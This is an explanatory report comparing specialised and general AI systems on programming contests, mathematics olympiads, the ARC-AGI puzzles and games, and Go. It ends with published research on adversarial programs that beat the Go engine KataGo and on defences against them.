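Ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, separate the two parts of the specialisation. In simulated contests, o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra training raised it to 1807, and the full selection procedure to 2214. o3 reached 2724 without the procedure. Under the Elo formula on which such ratings are based, a contestant rated $d$ points above another should finish ahead with probability

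$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

so o3 should beat o1-ioi about 95% of the time. Specialisation had gained 541 points over o1, slightly more than the 510 that o3 then gained over the specialist. It was a large improvement, but the next general model overtook it.

This does not show that the procedure had become useless, because o3 had far more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi and, in the olympiad test, more recent training data. OpenAI also did not report how o3 would have scored with the procedure added. Similar procedures still help weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) generated many programs with gpt-oss-120b, clustered and ranked them much as OpenAI had done, and reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad. The pipeline in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also passes the judge's verdicts on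 earlier submissions back to the model, for up to 50 rounds.

A high rating can also hide weakness on the hardest problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* lists GPT-5.2 with a Codeforces rating of 2590, above 99.9% of contestants. The model solved only 5.9% and 23.1% of the hard problems in two quarterly sets from another benchmark.

### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

In mathematics, specialised systems also came before general ones. Two DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024).

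AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. It combined a language model with a symbolic engine that derives consequences from geometric facts. The hard part of such a problem is often finding an extra point that makes the rest routine. The system added a point that created several pairs of similar triangles, and it produced a proof 19 seconds after receiving the problem in formal language.

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small trusted program checks every logical step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it searches for proofs. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests next steps based on what remains to be proved and estimates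 how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and explores the most promising branches. If a step splits the goal into parts that need 3 and 5 further steps, the estimate for the whole is 5, the length of the longer branch. This favours steps that divide a problem evenly.

These specialised systems still depended on general models. A version of Google's Gemini translated about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to train on. For contest problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Human experts also translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants have two sessions of 4.5 hours.

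### Practising on variants of one problem

AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its three solutions because it kept training during the contest, a method Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. It then writes more variants based on the promising ones, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the trained prover tries to prove or disprove the variants and the original problem. Lean checks each attempt, and the successful ones are used to update the copy's parameters.

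The result is a specialist in a single problem, which Hubert and colleagues call a "specialist agent" made from a "generalist model", though that model was general only within mathematics. Lean confirms every success, so the agent can learn from correct proofs without anyone knowing the solution in advance, whereas ordinary test-time training has no right answers to learn from. A badly chosen variant can do little harm to correctness, because it cannot make Lean accept a false proof.

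The gains were large but took a lot of computing. Hubert and colleagues measured this computing as time on a TPU, Google's AI chip, and tested the system on past non-geometry IMO problems and on the Putnam, an undergraduate contest.

| Method | Average computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
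| Practice on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row used 1,000 times the computing of the 12-hour search, which may explain part of the gain. On the IMO problems, each tenfold increase in computing added about 4 percentage points when the system only searched and about 5 when it moved on to practice. Longer searches might have stopped helping, though, in which case practice contributed more than this comparison suggests. The benefit also varied by subject. With practice, the system solved 75.7% of the number theory problems but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

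### Gold medals in ordinary prose

A year later, general language models did better without Lean. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that a version of Gemini solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. It worked from the official wording, wrote its proofs in ordinary prose and kept to the contest's time limit. The contest's coordinators graded its answers and gave it 35 points.

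DeepMind gave this version of Gemini some specialist preparation through extra reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and general hints about IMO questions. An experimental OpenAI model also solved five problems, without tools or internet access. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who attributed the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing at test time rather than a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Neither model was yet publicly available. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released contests, found that the models it evaluated scored below 40% on the same IMO.

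By 2026 the contest had become too easy to distinguish the best systems from one another. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got perfect scores in July. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026). The same article describes an informal test in which an investor, Deedy Das, gave the problems to four systems. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI scored 42 out of 42, as did the system from Axiom Math, a company that specialises in mathematics.

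Specialised systems have also kept improving. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Axiom's prover and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam in Lean. Axiom (2026) was surprised that its prover solved a geometry problem without a geometry engine, since DeepMind had built a separate system around that kind of component. General progress thus seems to have made some specialised parts unnecessary, even in specialised systems.

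### The Navier–Stokes proof

Contest problems have known solutions, but research problems may not. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, a smooth outside force can make a fluid that starts at rest reach unbounded speeds in a finite time. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000.

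OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to agents running on an unreleased model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". OpenAI says the model achieved unprecedented benchmark results, including in mathematics, and mentions no training specific to fluids. The model therefore appears to be general, but OpenAI has not described its training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was mathematics.

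OpenAI divided the model's agents into groups whose members could communicate with one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. It asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The winning group had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

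The arrangement was adaptive, since later prompts depended on earlier results. People made some of the important decisions, including which problem should get the most computing. They also replaced the model partway through with a version that had trained for longer. It is hard to say how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI gives no comparison with fewer agents on the same problem.

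Lean was used differently here than in AlphaProof, where its checks guide both the search and the learning. OpenAI describes the Lean work as a separate stage after the agents had found the proof, when GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. The agents could run code, so they may also have used Lean while searching for the proof, but OpenAI does not mention this. Quanta Magazine notes that the formal check gives mathematicians confidence that the result is correct.

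A dispute over credit bears on how new the problem was to the model. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent about a year on related questions, developing a method by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American reports that they used language models to work through the possibilities and in August proved that the Euler equations can blow up. Their version includes an outside force, unlike the one OpenAI's agents solved. Willison (2026) writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project.

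OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, a hint that such problems were within reach.

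### What carries over to other work

A new olympiad problem is usually a new example of a familiar kind of task, because models have been trained on thousands of earlier contest problems. The Navier–Stokes problem is stronger evidence that general training can carry over to unseen problems, since it had no published solution. However, the agents could still draw on a large literature about fluids.

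Checkable answers matter because they let a system turn repeated attempts into reliability. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a checker recognises every correct answer, the chance of at least one recognised success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each answer independently has a $p=1\%$ chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of $k=500$ answers is correct is 99.3%. Without a checker, picking one of the 500 at random would give a correct answer only 1% of the time.

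A slightly unreliable checker loses much of this benefit. Suppose that it accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If 1% of attempts are right, the proportion of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx17\%.$$

A model that reviews its own reasoning may well accept more than 5% of its mistakes. Lean's error rate on proofs is close to zero, but it cannot check whether a formal statement means the same as the original question. Hubert and colleagues' automatic translator correctly translated only 60% of 50 representative IMO problems on the first attempt. A valid proof of a mistranslated statement would not answer the original question.

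Some of the skill carries over to work with less feedback. OpenAI tested o1 on 65 software projects that came without public test cases, so it could not use the kind of selection procedure it had built for o1-ioi. On the first attempt, o1 completed 63.9% of the projects, more than its predecessors.

Professional work can be much harder for the same models. *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets 95% of a grading rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which had translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, passed 4.8%. Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the models with a perfect score in Das's olympiad test, passed none. One possible reason for the low scores is that tax work lacks a checker, since an accountant cannot submit 50 versions of a client's return and keep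 the one that the tax office accepts. But the pass mark is also strict, and the models may lack knowledge of tax practice.

None of these tests was adversarial. Olympiad organisers choose difficult problems, but they do so before the contest and do not look for weaknesses in a particular contestant's program.

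## ARC-AGI: puzzles that no system has seen before

A new olympiad problem resembles thousands of old ones that models have practised on. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles he designed to make such practice useless. In the accompanying paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can keep raising that skill by adding training data.

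Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from a thousand games and the other from ten million. He would call the first more intelligent. In much simplified form, his measure is the average over many tasks of

$$\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}.$$

The difficulty is high when the test cases are unlike anything the system has practised.

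Nobody can calculate these quantities for a large language model, so the puzzles are designed to control them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, explains how in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each puzzle comes with only a few examples and has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The rules involve no words, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the fact that objects persist.

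A simple invented puzzle has three examples, each a pair of five-by-five grids that are mostly black. In the first input, a blue cell is at the left end of the second row and a red cell is three places to its right. In the output, the two cells between them are blue as well. The other two examples follow the same pattern in different rows, with a green or orange first cell. In the test input, a yellow cell is at the top of the middle column and a red cell is at the bottom. The answer is to colour the three cells between them yellow.

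The rule "paint the next two cells to the right" also fits all three examples. People reject it because it gives the red cell no purpose, but the examples don't rule it out. As the no-free-lunch theorem implies, a solver needs some preference among the rules that fit. The puzzles therefore test whether a system prefers the same rules as the people who wrote the puzzles.

### From still grids to games

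Chollet's original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained difficult for five years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger helped little. In 2024, test-time training raised the best contest score to 53.5%. That December, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, using 172 times as much computing. Several models now score 98.5%.

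ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires more steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes per puzzle, up from 30 seconds in the first version. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to confirm that people can solve every one. ARC Prize published the 2025 costs below in its analysis of that year's results, and the 2026 cost in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

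| Date | System | Score on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, the contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system for refining answers | 54% | $30 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.1% | $2.74 |

Opus 4.8 beat Poetiq's score by 18 points at less than a tenth of the cost. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% by 17 November 2026, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (94.2%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (93.8%).

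ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine several mechanics.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If an AI completes a level in $a$ actions and the human baseline is $h$, it earns

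$$\min\left(1.15,\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it.

At launch the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Then, in September, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the set, but only with the right software around it. ARC Prize's standard setup preserves only the notes that a model chooses to write between moves. Its other setup, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results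 on the semi-private games, with the cost of each full run:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard setup | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Keeping the model's reasoning in context mattered more than the amount of effort. Astra's parameters stayed fixed, so anything it learned about a game had to be in its context, and the standard setup discarded much of that. OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of one game when its reasoning was retained, while no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level.

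Some might call the adapter unfair help. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer, but not software made for the benchmark. Comparing scores between the two setups is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% GPT-5.6 scored in the standard setup.

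The same caution applies to the latest scores. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, both from November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports only 70.3% for GPT-6.2 and 81.2% for Fable on the standard setup, which puts Fable ahead.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But its 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

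### How ARC Prize keeps the test unseen

ARC Prize divides the games into a public set of 25 and two hidden sets of 55 each. It uses one hidden set, called semi-private, to test companies' models through an API, so these games pass through the companies' servers and could leak. The other, fully private set is for the contest, where entrants submit programs that run without internet access. The rules require entrants to publish their code before they learn their official private scores.

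The designers made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different from them, because secrecy would be of little use if the two sets were too similar. They also tested each game for novelty, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is a practical version of the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity, since two games with the same underlying rules need only one set of instructions.

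A hidden test can still become less reliable with repeated use, because a team that tries many versions and reports the best score is partly selecting for luck. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports 189 runs on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Five runs of one small system averaged 33.1%, but the best reached 34.9%. The contest limits this effect by ranking entrants on private puzzles and hiding those scores until they have finished making changes.

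### Frontier models that refine their own programs

A frontier model can reason about a puzzle at length and then draw the answer, or it can write a program that turns each input into its output. An advantage of programs is that the system can test them on the examples. In one common method, the model writes many candidates, the system keeps those that come closest on the examples, and the model revises them. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes two such systems by a developer named Berman. One of them, which evolved instructions in English, scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 with xAI's Grok-4.

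However, passing the examples doesn't guarantee that a program is correct. In the invented puzzle, a program that painted two cells to the right would pass all three examples but fail the test.

In the games, a model can also check its ideas by acting. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added combat rules and a model of the moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what it observed. Chen and colleagues' agents did much the same, building a program for each machine. In both cases, a general model wrote a narrow program for its task.

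### Small models that retrain for each puzzle

NVARC, the 2025 contest winner, took a different approach. Its NVIDIA team started with a language model of 4 billion parameters, trained it on a large collection of real and artificial puzzles, and trained it again on each new puzzle. For the invented puzzle, test-time training of this kind would work as follows:

1. **Make variants.** The system hides the answer to one example and uses the other two as its examples. With three choices of hidden answer and eight rotations and reflections, it has 24 practice puzzles. Swapping colours produces many more.
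2. **Update a copy.** It trains a copy of the model briefly on the practice puzzles. To save memory, it usually changes only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter.
3. **Predict.** The copy solves the real test in several rotated and recoloured versions, and the system reverses each change to recover an answer in the original form.
4. **Vote.** The system chooses the answers that occur most often, or those to which the copy gives the highest probability across the versions. ARC-AGI-2 allows two attempts per test grid.
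5. **Discard the copy.** The next puzzle starts with the original model.

If $\theta$ stands for the original parameters and $\phi$ for the adapter, the second step looks for the $\phi$ that minimises

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{i}-\log p_{\theta,\phi}\big(t(y_i)\mid t(x_i),\,t(D_{-i})\big).$$

Here $(x_i,y_i)$ is the example whose answer the system hides, $D_{-i}$ contains the remaining examples, and $t$ is a rotation, reflection or change of colours. The loss is low when the copy assigns a high probability to the hidden answers.

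The rotations give the copy the practice with vertical gaps that it needs for the test. But every gap in the practice puzzles is two cells long, because the examples contain no other length, so the copy might still learn to paint two cells and stop.

These examples come with correct answers, an advantage AlphaProof also had when it practised on variants. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tested how much the answers matter on ARC-AGI-1. Training on each puzzle's examples improved accuracy, but the gain disappeared when the researchers replaced the answers with wrong ones, so the copy was learning the rule and not just the format.

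The system discards the copy after each puzzle, so it is no better at its hundredth puzzle than at its first. This is not continual learning, but it does help reliability, because the original model never changes and earlier test results still apply to it.

The Tiny Recursive Model is far smaller, with 7 million parameters. It applies the same network repeatedly, revising a draft answer each time. The paper describing it won the top paper award from ARC Prize in 2025, but the model solved only 7.8% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes another small network, which learned from scratch in 90 minutes on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

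### The two approaches on the same hardware

Frontier models cost far more to run than these small systems, so their scores alone do not show which approach is better. Nguyen and Trinh made a fairer comparison by testing three open models under the contest's limits of four modest graphics processors and twelve hours.

| Model | How it solved the puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's model, with more training | Retrained on each puzzle | 33.1% (average) |
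| Qwen3.8-27B | Reasoned at length and also wrote programs | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Reasoned at length and tested programs | 56.7% (best) |

The Qwen models are general. To fit Flash-Next into memory, the researchers removed many of its experts, based on records of which ones it used for puzzles and code. The reduced model still did much better than the puzzle specialist.

A better system around the same general model raised the score again. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reports 87.2% on the contest's public leaderboard. Independent agents write and test programs, and another agent revises their answers. In the games, Frieder's agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. They scored 75.6% without training any parameters on the test games. According to Faisal, the overall winner on ARC-AGI-2, Yi-Chia Chen,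 scored 91.25% on the private puzzles in results announced on 4 December 2026.

General models have therefore scored higher, even on limited hardware, but it is less clear that they are more intelligent by Chollet's definition. His formula divides by prior knowledge and experience. Vakde's network was trained on roughly a thousand puzzles, while a Qwen model was trained on a large part of the internet, so the formula might rate the small network higher. Anyone who only needs puzzles solved would still choose the general model.

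### Practice on similar puzzles

Frontier models may owe much of their progress to practice on puzzles like these, and ARC Prize believes this is true of the first two versions. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbers for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. After millions of rounds, few hidden puzzles will differ much from those in the training data. A hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzle is then no longer an unseen task, because the model has already trained on puzzles of the same kind.

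Training on more puzzles doesn't always help. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules, but adding them to the small model's training never improved on the version trained only on real puzzles. This is limited evidence, because the model had already been trained on many artificial puzzles and the new ones differed from the real ones in obvious ways. Only 10% of the new puzzles' outputs, for example, had the same shape as the input, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set.

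The games are a better answer, since the designers made the hidden ones unlike the public ones. Even between public games, narrow preparation often fails to carry over. Researchers hired by ARC Prize designed software around three public games and then tested it on the rest. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Systems that do well on the grids do not necessarily do well on the games either. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the grids of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

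But the format of the games has been public since March 2026, and developers can generate practice games much as they generated puzzles. Scores rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that came from practice because the companies keep their training data secret. The action count does not help, because it covers only what a model does inside a game. The results are good evidence that frontier models can work out the rules of a new game within a known format, but weaker evidence about tasks whose format is also new.

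### From games to paid work

ARC Prize argues in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the games, like real tasks, require an agent to handle novelty and ambiguity, to plan and to adapt. It also points out that scores on ARC-AGI-1 jumped when the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, before coding agents built on such models became widely useful. This is some evidence that the benchmark can predict practical usefulness, although reasoning models also improved on many other tests at the time.

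Models that score well on the games do not always do well at other work. GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed the games, failed almost all its attempts at the tax benchmark described earlier. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better on tax but worse on the games, scoring 72.4%. Tax work requires a lot of specific knowledge, which the games deliberately exclude. Chollet's supporters can reply that the games were only meant to measure one necessary ability, not overall competence. If so, a low score is more informative than a high one, because an agent that cannot work out a simple game will probably struggle with an unfamiliar office system, while one that can may still fail for other reasons.

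ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are much simpler than the real world, with fixed rules and definite goals. A bad move loses a few points at most, while an agent's mistake at work can delete a live database. No opponent in the games studies a particular model and changes the game to exploit its weaknesses. ARC Prize hopes to release the next version, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. It will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

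## KataGo: a superhuman Go program beaten by an adversary

In Go, an opponent can study a particular program and look for its weaknesses. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, is a specialist that plays only Go. It plays far better than any human, but researchers trained a beginner-level program that beats it in almost every game.

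### How KataGo learned, and how strong it is

KataGo learns by playing against itself. For each position, a neural network gives every possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. A search program uses these estimates to explore likely continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities better match the search results and its estimated chance of winning better matches the outcome of the game. The improved network guides a better search in the next games, and the cycle repeats. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reported that KataGo took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors to surpass ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

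The mid-2022 version of KataGo had learned from an estimated 57 million games, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022; a different Wang from the one who proposed the parameter coverage ceiling). A person playing ten games a day would need more than 15,000 years to play that many. Without search, this version plays like a weak professional. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move, and KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128 visits. At 512 visits, its estimated Elo rating is more than 600 points above the best human's, which means that person would be expected to win at most about 3% of games.

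A more direct comparison comes from a July 2026 match in which the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, lost the first game to KataGo and won the next two, as 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. But he played with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game he chose an opening that used up much of the board early and then protected his lead. Shin is still well behind KataGo on equal terms, since he needed two extra stones to win the match.

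### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers did not let it use KataGo's parameters, but they could run KataGo's network on any position.

The adversary's training resembled KataGo's own, with two main changes. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. It also used KataGo's network to predict replies when it searched ahead, whereas a program in self-play uses its own. The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, they moved on to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

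The first adversary exploited the way games end. A game of Go is over when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass when the automatic scoring rules favoured the adversary. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the attack on the patched program, training a second adversary with 14% as much computing as KataGo's training, and it exposed a much more serious weakness.

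The second adversary also beat the original, unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. At 10 million visits, one move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. In five positions where KataGo had gone wrong with a million visits, it still chose a losing move every time when given a billion. The adversary needed only 600 visits per move. The adversary's win rates are a lower bound on KataGo's adversarial loss, where the allowed alterations are the opponent's legal moves, because a better attacker may exist.

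### Why KataGo loses a ring of stones

Stones of the same colour connected along the grid lines form a group. The empty points beside a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one.

The adversary begins by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones and takes control of most of the board, while the adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside. The adversary then fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures it, which is usually enough to win the game. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it in time, and even someone with a few months' experience might see this. But KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

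According to David Wu, the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone but cannot detect when that information has gone all the way round a ring. It would therefore count the same liberties several times and judge the ring to be very safe.

Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring itself matters. When they broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone, the network's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the state of the game was almost the same. This fits Wu's explanation but does not prove that double counting is the cause.

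### A beginner's program and its human imitators

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 public games on an online server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would easily beat the adversary. A rating gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent this circle, and KataGo's very high rating did not show that a program playing at a beginner's level could defeat it.

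Two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from records of the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the same server, a version of KataGo. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, whereas Shin needed a two-stone advantage to beat KataGo by ordinary play. Other players have since used the attack on several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code is not public. Keeping a program's parameters secret therefore gives limited protection if attackers can practise on a similar program.

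### Three defences and their new attackers

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They expected Go to be a favourable case for defence because the programs are very strong, an attacker has few possible moves each turn, and people can easily explain to a novice how to avoid the trap. For each defence, they trained new attackers against the finished program.

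| Defended program | New attack | Program's search (visits) | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training computing, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| The same | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| The same | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
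| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| The same | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| The same | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New program with a transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wu began the first defence in December 2022, having KataGo start about one in 1,250 of its practice games from hand-picked ring positions. He later increased the proportion. This seemed to work at first, and by May 2023 the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

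Tseng and colleagues went on to attack later versions of KataGo. One of their attackers did not use a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a situation where the rule against repeating an earlier board position then stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network even received a list of the moves it forbade. In February 2024 Wu added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training, but another ring attacker beat the May 2024 network.

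The second defence alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then an attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each attacker it had practised on, and the final version could beat all the earlier attackers. But at 4,096 visits, it lost most of its games to the last attacker, which had trained against it. A separate attacker, developed without access to the intermediate versions, also learned a ring attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the training provided some protection when KataGo had enough search.

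This protection also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended version from 2022 won 66% of its games against the final defended one at 4,096 visits each. The researchers devoted 18% of KataGo's practice games to the attackers, far more than Wu did.

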